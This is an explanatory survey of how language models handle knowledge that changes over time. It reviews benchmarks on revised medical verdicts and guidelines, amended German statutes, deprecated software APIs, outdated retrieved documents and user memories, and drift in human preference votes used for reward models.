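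A model that predicts new text badly can still answer questions correctly, because new text also contains names and topics that nobody has asked about. To count wrong answers, researchers need questions whose right answer changed on a known date. Many such questions come from medicine, law and software.

### Medical reviews that changed their verdict

Cochrane, an international organisation, publishes systematic reviews, which collect the studies on one medical question and assess them together. It updates many reviews as new evidence appears. *Facts Fade Fast* (Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes, 2025) introduces MedRevQA, a dataset of 16,501 questions based on Cochrane abstracts from 2000 to January 2024. A language model turned each review's objective into a question and its conclusion into one of three verdicts: supported, refuted or not enough information.

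Cochrane had reviewed 1,535 of the topics more than once, and the verdict had changed for 512 of them. These form a second dataset, MedChangeQA. For example, a 2011 review found too little evidence to say whether long-term antibiotics prevent repeated urinary infections in children, but the 2019 update found that they may help. Two annotators, one of them a physician, checked all 512 pairs of verdicts by hand.

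The table gives F1 scores for eight models that answered without any documents. For each verdict, F1 combines how often the model is right when it gives that verdict with the share of questions with that correct verdict that it identifies. The table's scores are averages over the three verdicts, and 100 is perfect.

| Model | All questions | Changed questions, latest verdict | Changed questions, outdated verdict | Answers giving the outdated verdict |
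|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 42.9 | 31.1 | 34.1 | 39.4% |
| Mistral 24B | 45.7 | 33.7 | 33.9 | 38.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 39.3 | 34.1 | 26.7 | 32.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 38.7 | 26.0 | 30.8 | 35.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 43.8 | 32.2 | 33.9 | 40.6% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 37.9 | 33.2 | 29.3 | 32.0% |
| PMC-LLaMA 13B | 36.5 | 33.1 | 35.9 | 37.3% |
| BioMistral 7B | 40.9 | 35.3 | 36.3 | 37.1% |

On questions whose verdicts had changed, every model scored 3 to 13 points lower against the latest verdicts than it did on the full set. Six models' answers matched the outdated verdicts better than the latest ones, while Llama's and OLMo's matched the latest ones better.

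This is only weak evidence that the models had memorised the old verdicts. The models picked the outdated verdict 32–41% of the time, and random guessing among the three verdicts would pick it a third of the time. The most common change was from "not enough information" to a firm verdict, so a model that always answered "not enough information" would match 46% of the outdated verdicts and 31% of the latest ones without having memorised any reviews.

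The training cutoff explains little of the drop. Most of the latest verdicts date from before 2023, so the models could have learned them, and their outdated answers were not strictly stale. Yet the average score of five models was lower for every year after 2016 than for any earlier year. Vladika and colleagues found that the titles of older reviews appear more often than those of recent ones in OLMo's training text, which is public.

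### Medical guidelines that changed

Clinical guidelines, in which medical societies recommend treatments, give clearer evidence. For *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026) wrote 721 multiple-choice questions about recommendations that had changed. Each question offered the current recommendation, the outdated one, two plausible recommendations found in neither the current nor the outdated guideline, and "I don't know".

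GPT-5 chose the current recommendation 71% of the time, the outdated one 15% and one of the other two 3%. When it chose a wrong recommendation, it chose the outdated one about five times in six, compared with one in three by chance. The much smaller Llama 3.1 8B made more errors, but a smaller share of them, about two in three, were outdated answers.

Accuracy was gradually lower for newer guidelines, with no sharp drop at any model's cutoff. This is probably because recent guidelines are cited less often in the training text, and because a model can sometimes work out a new recommendation from trials published years earlier.

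Giving a model the new guideline removes most of these errors, but its answers can still be incomplete. In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on 1,709 guideline revisions, giving them the old recommendation and evidence from the updated guideline each time. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model, recognised the change in 98.0% of cases and gave clinically correct advice in 91.6%, but applied the revision in full in only 77.9%. An incomplete answer might name the new treatment but leave out which patients should get it.

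Most of these incomplete answers had omissions but no outdated content. The small model Qwen3-4B applied 58.5% of revisions in full, but only 5.9% of its answers retained old content. Telling the model to prioritize the new evidence reduced that to 4.3% and left the share of complete answers almost unchanged. However, when two clinicians read 300 of the model's answers, they judged 144 incomplete, of which 61 were clinically incorrect.

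### German statutes before and after an amendment

An old legal rule often still applies to old events. *Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) therefore tests for both post-cutoff staleness, which is applying a rule that has changed since the cutoff, and recency bias, which is applying today's rule to a case that an earlier version governs.

The researchers used a language model to write 697 questions from successive versions of six German statutes. Two senior law students and a qualified lawyer accepted 312 of them, in three groups:

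- 115 questions depend on an amendment made after November 2024. In one, a tenant objects to an eviction notice by email in February 2025. The objection is valid because the law has accepted emails since 1 January 2025, whereas it previously required a signed letter.
- 113 questions depend on one older provision. In March 2017, a police officer orders a blood test for a suspected drunk driver without asking a judge who is available. This was unlawful then but became lawful in August 2017.
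- 84 questions combine several provisions, at least one of them in an older version. An auditor's negligence in March 2020 costs a company €1.2 million. The company can recover only €1 million, the limit at the time, although the present limit of €1.5 million would cover the whole loss.

Each model answered without documents, with web search, and with each of two retrieval systems. Both retrieval systems took the date from the question and discarded every version of the law not in force on that day. One then fetched the six passages most similar to the question, while the other showed the model the statute's table of contents and let it choose the paragraphs. Another language model graded the answers, and its scores agreed well with a legal expert's on a sample of 192.

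The table gives the share of answers with a fully correct outcome.

| Questions | Model | No documents | Web search | Date filter, similar passages | Date filter, table of contents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the cutoff | ChatGPT-5.1 | 40% | 47% | 83% | 83% |
| | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 24% | 63% | 87% | 83% |
| One older provision | ChatGPT-5.2 | 50% | 47% | 73% | 73% |
| | Claude Opus 4.5 | 35% | 64% | 79% | 81% |
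| | DeepSeek V3.2 | 37% | 40% | 50% | 44% |
| Several provisions | ChatGPT-5.2 | 43% | 39% | 57% | 62% |
| | Claude Opus 4.5 | 26% | 64% | 74% | 79% |
| | DeepSeek V3.2 | 27% | 30% | 39% | 45% |

ChatGPT-5.1's score of 40% without documents is worse than it looks, because many of the questions have a yes-or-no answer and guessing would get about half of those right. None of its 115 answers had fully correct legal reasoning, and it never declined to answer.

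Some of the other low scores come from the instructions. The researchers told the models to rely only on the legal texts provided and to decline if these were insufficient, but in the first setting the researchers gave them no texts. Claude Opus 4.5 declined 25 of the 113 questions about one older provision, arguably as instructed.

The two retrieval systems did about equally well on questions about new amendments, so filtering by date probably matters more than the search method. In a further test on some of the questions, accuracy fell substantially when the researchers removed the date filter. However, the test favored the filter because every question contained a date that a simple pattern-matching program could find, and the database held the past versions of each statute. Germany has no official database like this, so the researchers relied on a private website. Even when given the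 right version, the models reasoned fully correctly on only about half of the post-cutoff questions.

### Software written for old versions

Programmers build on libraries, which are packages of ready-made code. When a library's developers want to retire a function, they usually deprecate it first, which means it still works but triggers a warning until a later version removes it. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (Ashik, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study which found that models used deprecated functions at rates of 25–38% across eight Python libraries.

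In *Benchmarking API Drift in LLM-Generated Quantum Code Across Successive SDK Versions*, Rasyidi and Faiz (2026) tested 17 newer models on Qiskit, a library for programming quantum computers. They asked each model to solve 50 tasks for each of three named versions and ran every program. The table gives the share of programs that ran on the requested version without an error or a warning.

| Model | Version 0.43 (April 2023) | Version 1.3 (November 2024) | Version 2.0 (March 2025) |
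|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 72% | 43% | 85% |
| GPT-5.4 | 69% | 27% | 70% |
| Grok 4.20 | 59% | 51% | 63% |
| Llama 3.3 | 35% | 4% | 13% |

Llama 3.3's training text ended in December 2023, before the two later versions of Qiskit existed. Most of its failures came from trying to load parts of Qiskit that were not there. Claude Opus 4.7 failed less than half as often, and more than half of its failures were deprecation warnings. These are milder, but a programmer can easily ignore them until an upgrade breaks the program.

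Models also choose old versions of software libraries. In *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave ten models 1,000 programming questions from Stack Overflow and asked them to note a version beside each library. Depending on the model, the typical version was 9 to 31 months older than the model's knowledge cutoff. For GPT-5.4, it was about 16 months older. For the popular Python library `requests`, 75% of the version labels were 2.31.0, although more than 50 versions exist.

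Old library versions can have security flaws that later ones fix. Depending on the model, 37–56% of the tasks involved at least one library version with a publicly known flaw, and 72–91% of those flaws had become public before the model's cutoff. These figures overstate how often models make bad choices, because the researchers included only libraries with at least one recorded flaw and, where a model gave no version, counted the flaws in the latest one. Three quarters of the questions also dated from 2020 to 2022, which may have led the models towards old versions. Telling the models to choose safe versions made little difference, but supplying version numbers from an outside source reduced the flaws substantially.

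Documentation helps too, though it doesn't guarantee a working program. Ashik and colleagues tested 11 older models on 270 library changes made after the models' cutoffs. With only a short description of the change, 75% of the programs tried to use the change, and 43% of those ran. With the full documentation, those figures rose to 93% and 66%. Changed functions were harder than new or replaced ones, perhaps because the familiar name led the models to use the old settings. When the models also checked their own code, few programs ignored the change. Of those that did, 16% used the old function and 42% left out what the description required.

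### Two opposite errors

A model can err by giving the old answer to a question about the present, or the new answer to a question about the past. The first error is common because old answers usually appear in more text than new ones, and people often don't update that text. According to a study cited in *Don't Use a Cannon to Kill a Fly* (2025), programmers eventually replace only 22% of the deprecated function calls in their code. The rest remain available as training text, and nothing marks them as out of date.

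The second error appears when researchers ask about an earlier date. When Guan, Jin and colleagues reworded their medical questions to ask what the earlier guideline had recommended, the models were 25–54% as accurate as they were on the current guidelines. This alone does not prove that the models prefer new answers, since they may never have learned which recommendation belonged to which year.

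A further test supports that second explanation. The researchers asked models whether they agreed with an old and a new recommendation, as of every year from 2000 to 2026. A model that linked each recommendation to its dates would switch from the old one to the new one in the year of the update. GPT-5 did so in 4% of cases. In 13% it preferred the new recommendation for every year, and in 78% its answers changed irregularly from year to year. The main problem was therefore a weak link between facts and dates.

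Something similar may explain why Qiskit 1.3 was so difficult. When GPT-5.4 was asked for version 1.3 programs in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, only 25% of the programs it wrote passed on that version, but 69% passed on version 2.0. Rasyidi and Faiz suggest that the model often writes in the newest style whatever version the user names. Some of the failing programs may have run but triggered a warning, which the benchmark counts as a failure.

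Web search can keep a model from applying outdated law, but it can also lead the model to apply current law to older cases. In the German study, web search helped both models with recent amendments but slightly lowered ChatGPT-5.2's scores on questions about older law. When Prior and colleagues split the historical questions at October 2014, models with web search scored 0.20 to 0.24 higher (out of 1) on the later cases. The difference was not significant when models had no documents or when the date filter was on, so it probably came from search results skewed towards current law. Prior and colleagues call their overall evidence for recency bias mixed.

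These results are a reason not to give a general instruction to prefer the newest answer. That instruction would help someone asking about current tenancy law but mislead a lawyer defending the driver from 2017.

### Whether newer models lose accuracy faster

Zhu and colleagues built a test called FreshBench from research papers, news articles and Wikipedia edits with known dates. According to Prior and colleagues' summary of the results, newer models were more capable but often lost accuracy faster after their release.

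A newer model can lose more accuracy over time than an older one and still be the safer choice. Suppose an older model answers 60% of questions correctly at release and 50% of questions about events a year later, while a newer model goes from 85% to 65%. The newer model loses twice as many points because it had more accuracy to lose, but it is more accurate at both times.

A steep drop in accuracy after a model's cutoff can be a sign of good recent knowledge. In the tests on dated events, Grok-4 stayed accurate up to its cutoff, while Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy began to fall much earlier. A test that starts at the cutoff would therefore show a larger loss for Grok-4.

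A newer model may also choose library versions that are further behind its cutoff. According to Wang and colleagues, the typical version chosen by Qwen3-235B came out in March 2023, 21 months before the model's cutoff. The typical version chosen by the newer Qwen3.5-397B came out in June 2023, 31 months before its cutoff. The cutoff had moved forward by 13 months, but the typical version by only three. The size of both gaps is uncertain because Wang and colleagues got the cutoffs by asking the models, which often give the wrong date.

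For someone choosing a model, accuracy on the day of use matters more than how fast it declines. A fast decline is mainly a reason to retest the model sooner.

### Continued pretraining and what it overwrites

The obvious way to update a model's outdated knowledge is to change its weights, the internal numbers that hold that knowledge. In continued pretraining, the developer trains an existing model further on newer text. This costs less than training a new model, but the weights that encode the new text also encode much of the old. Each adjustment makes the new text more probable, and nothing in the new text trains the model to keep what it learned before. The resulting loss of earlier knowledge is called catastrophic forgetting.

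In their review of medical AI, Guan and colleagues point out that forgetting harms future patients too. A hospital might update a model with records from a year with no cases of a rare disease. The model could then fail to recognise the next case, even though the right diagnosis has not changed.

The review lists three kinds of protection: mixing old examples into the new training data, penalising large changes to the weights, and freezing the most important parts of the model. All three have drawbacks. For example, old examples preserve outdated answers along with knowledge that is still true, and a model with many frozen weights has less room to learn.

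Two of the models tested in *Facts Fade Fast*, PMC-LLaMA and BioMistral, are general models that their developers trained further on biomedical papers, including the Cochrane abstracts, without marking which findings were current. Both still agreed slightly better with outdated verdicts than with the latest ones. The study did not test the original general models, so it can't show how much the extra training helped or what it erased.

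Prior and colleagues describe LexTempus, a system designed to add new legal knowledge to a model without overwriting the old. It freezes the original model and attaches small trainable modules to it, adding another when the system starts to predict new legal text poorly. For each question, it selects the modules that best fit the period and subject. This preserves knowledge of older law, but the system still can't learn a new statute until it has text about it.

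The developer of a general-purpose model also has to repeat much of the post-training and testing after such an update, because new training can change behaviour unrelated to the facts it was meant to correct. Guan and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-4 took the same radiology examination twice, several months apart, and gave different answers to 25.5% of the questions. Some of those differences could come from chance variation between runs rather than forgetting.

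### Editing a single fact

Fact editing is meant to be more precise because it changes only the weights that most influence one answer. But changing one fact can also change the correct answers to other questions. After an edit that makes Andy Burnham the British prime minister, the model should also give a new answer to "Who lives at 10 Downing Street?" but keep its answer to "Who was prime minister in 2025?" A test that repeats only the edited question would miss errors on either of these.

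Van Adrichem and colleagues edited a small model to change its current year. Changing the year the model stated left its choice of verbs almost unchanged, and vice versa. An edit can therefore pass the direct test and leave closely related behaviour unchanged. The study covered one unusual fact in one small model, so it does not show how often edits fail in general.

Models can miss the consequences of a new fact even when the fact is in the prompt, as the medical revisions showed. Editing one association gives a model less information than a full guideline does, so there is little reason to expect the edited model to infer more of the consequences.

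Deprecated functions are promising targets for model editing because each has a definite name and often a recommended replacement. *Don't Use a Cannon to Kill a Fly* proposes handling them with quick, lightweight edits. *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* (2026) objects that a deprecated function doesn't always have a single replacement, since a programmer can often finish the same piece of code in several ways. It proposes unlearning instead, which makes the model less likely to use the old function without prescribing a substitute. It also notes that earlier unlearning studies had not explicitly tested whether removing one function changed how a model used unrelated ones.

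*Towards Knowledge Alignment in Code LLMs* (2026) reports that unlearning reduced the use of deprecated functions and increased the use of correct replacements. But the original models rarely used deprecated functions when the surrounding code was already up to date. Showing the model current code may therefore provide much of the benefit without changing its weights.

Unlearning also removes old knowledge that some users still need. A company that still runs Qiskit 0.43 needs code for that version, just as a court needs the 2017 rules for a 2017 case. Deleting the old knowledge reduces errors for users who need current answers but risks more errors for users like these.

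Retrieval avoids this choice, because a document store can hold both versions with their dates.

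## How expired documents and memories mislead a model

Keeping both versions of a fact in a document store helps only if the retrieval system fetches the right one and the model uses it properly.

### Where age enters the retrieval pipeline

Before anyone asks a question, a retrieval system copies the documents, cuts them into passages and stores each passage in an index with a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When a question arrives, the system turns it into the same kind of list and fetches the passages whose numbers match most closely.

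The copies in a system's index can fall behind the original documents. If the system copied a hospital's guideline in March and the hospital changed it in May, the index holds the March text until the next copy. Splitting a document into passages can also remove its date. If a guideline gives the year only on its title page, the passage with the recommended dose reaches the model undated. A date that survives can still mislead, because some websites show when a page was last uploaded rather than when it was written.

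Ranking is unreliable when an index holds several versions of one document, because they match a question almost equally well. If there are five old versions and one current one, and the system in effect picks three of the six at random, the current version has a 50% chance of reaching the model. The chance is lower if the question uses a term that appears only in the old versions.

### When an old document overturns a correct answer

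*Stale-Document Poisoning* measures the harm from a single old document. The researchers collected 317 cases in which official sources had reversed a rule or recommendation: 87 in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in platform policy. Each case has a question, the current and former answers, and a short document supporting each answer.

An old document harms an answer if the model is right without the document and wrong with it. The harm rate is the share of initially correct answers that become wrong when the model is given old documents. If a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly without the documents and gets 20 of those 60 wrong with them, the harm rate is 20/60, or 33%.

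The most detailed comparison tested two small open models on medical questions. The researchers varied the document's label and whether the prompt told the model to follow the document when it conflicted with the model's existing knowledge.

| Prompt | Qwen2.5-7B (51 questions) | Llama-3.1-8B (53 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral label, no instruction | 37% | 30% |
| "Most current" label, no instruction | 61% | 34% |
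| Neutral label, told to follow the document | 75% | 66% |
| "Most current" label, told to follow the document | 76% | 66% |

With the neutral label, the instruction made 19 more answers wrong in each model and corrected none. Developers have good reason to use such instructions, which discourage a model from making things up, but they become less safe as the documents go out of date.

Larger models were not consistently safer. With the instruction to follow the document, harm rates for four open models ranged from 17% (Llama-3.1-70B on software) to 91% (the same model on medicine). Without a document, GPT-5.5 answered at least 92% of the questions in every field correctly, but old documents overturned 74 of its 83 correct medical answers. They also overturned 12 of 46 in law, 2 of 18 in software and 2 of 15 in platform policy, though these samples are too small for reliable rates. The paper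 doesn't state whether GPT-5.5 was given the instruction, which roughly doubled the harm in the two small models.

The models followed current documents just as readily. When six open models were given the current document for the medical questions, again with the instruction, it corrected 97–100% of their wrong answers and made none of their right answers wrong.

Whether retrieval helps with questions like these therefore depends on how many documents are outdated and how much the model already knows. Qwen2.5-7B answered 51 of the 87 medical questions correctly by itself. It answered 35 more correctly with current documents and 39 fewer with outdated ones, so retrieval helps it when fewer than about 47% of the documents are outdated. GPT-5.5 could gain at most four correct answers from current documents and lose 74 to outdated ones, so retrieval helps it only when fewer than about 5% are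 outdated. The calculation applies only to questions whose answers have changed, and most documents in an ordinary store are about facts that haven't changed.

These tests gave the model one document at a time, usually a single sentence with a year. A real system supplies several longer passages, and a current one among them might alert the model to the conflict. Longer passages may also mention later revisions. But three old passages that agree could be more persuasive than one. The harm rates show how strongly a model can defer to an old document, but not how often users of a real system get a wrong answer because of one.

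### Dates and periods of validity

A careful reader could reject an old document after checking its date. To test whether models do this, the researchers chose 50 reversals for which official sources stated when the old recommendation stopped applying. They showed each model the same old document, question and pair of possible answers twice, changing only the date on which the question was supposedly asked.

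The paper mentions a legal reversal that shows how such an item works. In *Chevron* (1984), the US Supreme Court established that courts should defer to a federal agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law, but the Court overruled this doctrine in 2024. An item could include a document that describes the doctrine as of 1984 and ask whether a court should defer to an agency. The right answer is yes if the prompt gives the date as 2023 and no if it gives 2025. In a further version, the prompt also states that the doctrine applied until 2024.

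The researchers took the share of old answers while the document was valid and subtracted the share after it had expired. A model that always switches when the document expires scores 1, and a model that ignores the date scores 0.

| Model | Dates only | End of validity in a sentence | End of validity in a small table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
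| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.14 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

The two large models made the right switch for only 6 and 7 of the 50 items when given just dates, but for 50 and 47 when a sentence stated the end of validity.

Part of this contrast arises because the task is harder when the prompt gives only the dates. The model must then have learned in training that the Court overruled *Chevron* in 2024. Once the prompt states the end date, the model only has to compare 2025 with 2024. Some of the low scores may therefore reflect missing knowledge rather than a failure to use dates. If the prompt didn't give today's date, the model would also have to estimate the current year.

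The researchers also examined the internal activations of the two large models, using up to 20 items per model on which the answer already changed with the date. When they copied the activations at the question's date from the "valid" prompt into the "expired" one, the model's preference changed about as much as if they had changed the date itself. Copying the activations at the document's own date had almost no effect. The parts of the model that carried the effect also helped it compare ordinary dates and numbers, so the models seem to handle an end date by simple comparison.

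The owner of a document store can do this comparison before the model sees anything. Each document gets a start date and, once something replaces it, an end date. The system keeps a document only if

start date ≤ date the question is about < end date

The date filter in the German law tests worked this way, but somebody has to enter the end date. This is fairly easy for a statute, because the amendment states when it takes effect. A blog post with an outdated tip has no official end date, and its author may never update it.

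A possible substitute is to ask the model whether each document is still current. Given the dates of the source and the question, Llama-3.1-8B labelled all 87 outdated medical recommendations as superseded, but it also gave that label to 39 of the 87 current ones. Qwen2.5-7B labelled 86 of the current recommendations and only 10 of the outdated ones as current, so its labels could have filtered out most of the outdated documents. But Qwen2.5-7B may have rejected those documents only because their dates were old, in which case it would also reject old advice that still holds.

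The models did not act on these judgments when they answered. In separate prompts that told them to follow the document, Qwen gave a wrong or unclear answer to 36 of the 49 questions where it had called the old recommendation uncertain. Llama did so for 35 of the 53 questions where it had called the recommendation superseded. A system that uses such judgments should therefore remove the document, not just ask the model to be careful.

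### Ranking newer documents higher

If the end dates are missing, a system can still favour newer documents. The re-ranker in the same study takes the four passages most similar to the question and scores each one:

score = 0.5 × similarity + 0.5 × recency + 0.1 if the text says it replaces something

Recency runs from 0 for the oldest document in the index to 1 for the newest. Suppose the current guideline is from 2024 and has a similarity of 0.80, while two older versions from 2015 and 2004 have similarities of 0.86 and 0.84. Similarity alone would put the 2015 version first. With recency included and no bonus for any version, the scores are 0.90 for 2024, 0.71 for 2015 and 0.42 for 2004.

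Suppose a website re-uploads the 2004 version with a 2025 date. That version now scores 0.92 and the 2024 guideline scores 0.85, so the oldest text ranks first.

The researchers tested the re-ranker on an index with one current and two outdated documents per question. The table shows the error rates when all the dates were correct.

| Questions and model | Similarity only | With recency |
|---|---|---|
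| Law, Qwen2.5-7B | 64% | 54% |
| Law, GPT-4o | 70% | 61% |
| Medicine, Qwen2.5-7B | 61% | 56% |
| Medicine, GPT-4o | 62% | 53% |

The gains were 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points, and three of the four were statistically significant. More than half of the answers were still wrong. These rates appear to cover all 100 legal and 87 medical questions, including some the model would have got wrong without any document, so they are not comparable with the harm rates above.

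Without dates, three of the four error rates fell by 1 to 4 points and one rose by about 1 point, but none of the changes was significant. With wrong dates, the re-ranker never chose the current document, which was worse than ignoring dates. Even if every date were correct, a document's age would not show whether it is still valid, since a guideline from 2010 may still apply.

### What assistants remember about their users

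An assistant that remembers facts about its user has a small document store about one person. No one publishes dated updates when that person's life changes, so the assistant has to work out from ordinary conversation when a stored fact is no longer true.

Some memories expire on a predictable date. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes how ChatGPT's first memory feature, from 2024, saved notes during a conversation, mainly when the user asked it to. The notes tended to go stale, so someone back from a trip to Singapore could ask for a takeaway and get a list of restaurants in Singapore. ChatGPT now rewrites its notes in the background, so a trip planned for July becomes a past trip once the month is over. Patel reports in *Supersede* (2026) that the success rate on OpenAI's own test of time-sensitive questions rose from 9.4% in 2024 to 75.1% in 2026. OpenAI has not released the test, so outsiders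 can't judge how hard the questions are.

Other memories expire because of something the user mentions in passing. *STALE* (Chao, Bai et al., 2026) contains 400 cases in which a later remark makes an earlier one out of date without contradicting it. In half of them, both remarks concern the same fact, as when a user who lives in Seattle later mentions setting up utilities for a new apartment in Portland. In the other half, a change in one fact affects another, as when someone who cycles to work every day mentions a broken leg.

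The researchers placed both remarks in a long chat history and asked three kinds of question. For the direct question, they asked whether the user still cycles to work. For the loaded question, they asked for a bike maintenance plan as if the user still did. For the practical request, they asked for a commuting plan for the week without mentioning the bike or the leg. Each cell below gives the success rate first for changes to the same fact, then for changes that affect another fact.

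| System | Direct question | Loaded question | Practical request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92% / 69% | 30% / 14% | 71% / 55% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76% / 42% | 4% / 3.5% | 39% / 23% |
| GPT-5.4 | 35% / 9% | 2% / 2% | 29% / 17% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 30% / 9.5% | 0% / 0% | 11% / 1.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini with CUPMem | 91% / 89% | 78% / 75% | 32% / 43% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the ordinary models, usually recognised an outdated memory when asked about it directly, but mostly went along with questions that assumed the old fact was still true. This is partly understandable, since such a question is evidence that the fact still holds. Some cases are also debatable. In one, the assistant is expected to conclude that a user has left Portland because they found a desert scorpion in their boot, but the user could be on holiday.

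Separate memory programs, which store facts and retrieve them later, mostly didn't help. For the direct questions, one called LightMem retrieved the new remark 77.5% of the time but ranked the old one first 88.2% of the time. The problem began when it stored the new remark. The matching old entry was among the three closest memories in 60.5% of cases, but LightMem classified only 3.3% of those entries as needing an update.

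Another program, Zep, stores facts with periods of validity, which are useful only if the program recognises the remark that ends them. Zep succeeded on 6.0% of the questions overall. GPT-4o-mini, the model it ran on, succeeded on only 8.7% without Zep, even though the researchers had included both remarks in its input.

As soon as new information arrives, CUPMem, a prototype by Chao and colleagues, looks for old memories that the information might affect, including ones on other subjects, and marks each as still valid, outdated, replaced or unknown. CUPMem raised GPT-4o-mini's overall success rate from 8.7% to 68.0%, but the model still did worse than Gemini 3.1 Pro on practical requests. Marking a memory as outdated is also safer than deleting it, because the memory may become true again, as when a user's broken leg heals and they go back to cycling.

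*VitaBench 2.0* (Chen, Zhang et al., 2026) tests agents on more realistic errands, such as ordering food and booking travel. The benchmark has 56 invented users and 819 tasks. Each user's preferences change about 48 times on average, but only about 12 of those changes make an existing memory wrong (7.5 deletions and 4.8 modifications). The other 36 are additions. The agent has to infer the changes from chats and orders, and about a fifth of that activity is misleading, such as orders placed for someone else.

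The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 50.3% of the tasks with the full history, 45.4% with a summary it wrote and updated, and 43.0% with passages retrieved by similarity. VitaBench doesn't separately score whether a model notices that a preference has been replaced, and these totals are a poor substitute because many failures have other causes. Even when given the correct current preferences, the best families of models completed only slightly more than half of the tasks.

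For one user, the self-written summary replaced an old food preference with the new one, while similarity search still drew on old records stored beside the new ones. She gave up spicy food for light Cantonese dishes in March. In June, the summary recorded the switch, but the search returned her old orders of hotpot and spicy noodles. When she asked for a dessert in September, the closest match was a spicy Sichuan order from four years earlier. Late in the year she stopped eating pork, but the search missed the change and still returned pork hotpot.

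Outdated memories become a bigger problem as the history grows. Uddin, Shubham and colleagues (2026), in *From Recall to Forgetting*, score answers in a way that penalises the use of expired facts:

score = share of required facts included − weight × share of expired facts used

The weight is the number of expired facts to avoid divided by the total number of facts checked, and the score can't fall below zero. If an answer should contain three current facts and avoid one expired fact, an answer that contains all four facts scores 1 − 0.25 × 1, or 0.75, though it would get full marks on an ordinary recall test.

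The average penalty for six memory programs rose from 18.2 points with a week of conversations to 29.5 with three months, on a 300-point scale. For language models that read the conversations directly without extra reasoning, it fell from 32.6 to 17.8, but only because the longer histories no longer fitted into their input. Uddin and colleagues also examined 25 bad recommendations by the best memory program and traced 16 to old preferences. In one, the program suggested a historical biography to a reader who had moved from non-fiction to contemporary novels.

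A summary that a model writes for itself can instead lose the new fact altogether. Patel, who works for a company that builds AI memory, tested GPT-5.4 on 78 questions about facts that had changed during a conversation. It answered 92% correctly with the whole conversation and 77% when it had to rely on its own notes of at most 300 characters. In some of the errors, the model had simply lost the fact. For example, when asked where a user's friend Rachel had moved, it answered that it had no information about her. Patel didn't test facts that stayed the same, so we can't tell how much of the drop came from the changes and how much from the short notes.

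Longer notes didn't solve the problem in a smaller test with GPT-4.1 mini. Its accuracy fell from 68% to 28% when the history grew from about two conversations to 48, and giving it 24 times as much room for notes left accuracy at 28%. The test had only 25 questions, so it could have missed a moderate improvement. Training may help. In a single run, training a small model on invented conversations raised its score on the 78 real questions from 7 correct answers to 13.

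## How much human preferences change over time

The votes used to train a reward model come from many people and may be years old by the time a developer uses them. They become outdated only if people's judgments change systematically. If people merely answer inconsistently, old votes are as useful as new ones.

### Noise, drift and new voters

Suppose a developer shows the same two chatbot answers, one long and one short, to voters in 2025 and again in 2026, and gets different results. Some voters may like both about equally and pick almost at random, which is noise. Others may have come to prefer short answers and will keep choosing them, which is a lasting change. The 2026 voters may also be different people. If enthusiasts reject 10% of answers and sceptics reject 30%, then increasing the share of sceptics from 20% to 60% raises the overall rejection rate from 14% to 22%, even though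 nobody has changed their mind. Voters may also still prefer the same answer but no longer find either one good enough, because their standard has risen.

Asking the same people the same question twice helps distinguish drift from noise. Suppose 100 people vote for either a short answer or a long one, and 20 of them switch when they vote again later. Noise is a good explanation if ten switch in each direction, but a poor one if 18 of the 20 switch to the short answer, because noise alone would produce such an uneven split only about once in 2,500 times. Drift also grows with the time between votes, whereas noise is about as large after a day as after a year.

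People's judgments can vary considerably even when their preferences haven't changed. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of chatbot answers twice, three days apart. When they had first called an answer much better, they preferred it again 73.9% of the time, compared with 58.6% when they had called it only slightly better. Few people's tastes change in three days, so a later survey would have to find more disagreement than this to be evidence of drift.

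*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) has an example of each pattern. Two annotators read examples of antithesis from research papers, such as sentences beginning "Rather than", and marked the ones they found annoying. Each judged 80 examples a second time without knowing it. One annotator changed three answers to "annoying" and four away from it, as expected from noise. The other changed only two answers, but called 5.6% of recent examples annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, which they labelled on a different day. The rate was flat within each batch, so this annotator may have started the second with a stricter standard.

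Some votes may not record a preference at all. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) cites a 1964 study by Converse in which people who answered the same political questions months apart gave almost random answers on some issues. Other people form a preference on the spot, so they may choose A over B and then rate B higher. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent annotators from their data, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. They treat consistency over time as one sign of a genuine preference. This is reasonable over a few days, but over several years the same test would also discard people who had really changed their minds.

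### Votes on unchanged chatbots

A much larger set of repeated judgments comes from Chatbot Arena, a public website. A visitor writes a prompt, sees answers from two models and votes for the better one, a tie or both being bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed 1,260,967 of these votes from May 2023 to August 2024. They kept only votes between models that did not change during that period, such as dated versions of GPT-4 and models whose weights anyone can download.

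Keeping the models fixed is necessary because the site kept replacing weak models with better ones, which would lower the overall rejection rate even if the voters were exactly as strict as before. Much as the mugshot researchers gave each person a separate line, Chen and colleagues gave each of the 2,231 pairs its own level:

chance of a "both are bad" vote = level for this pair + β × months since May 2023

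Only changes in the votes on the same pair affect β. Its estimated value was 1.71 percentage points a month, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.4 to 2.1. The average share of "both are bad" votes was 17.1%. Fourteen pairs had at least 50 votes in both mid-2023 and 2024, and the share of "both are bad" votes rose for all of them, from an average of 15.5% to 23.3%.

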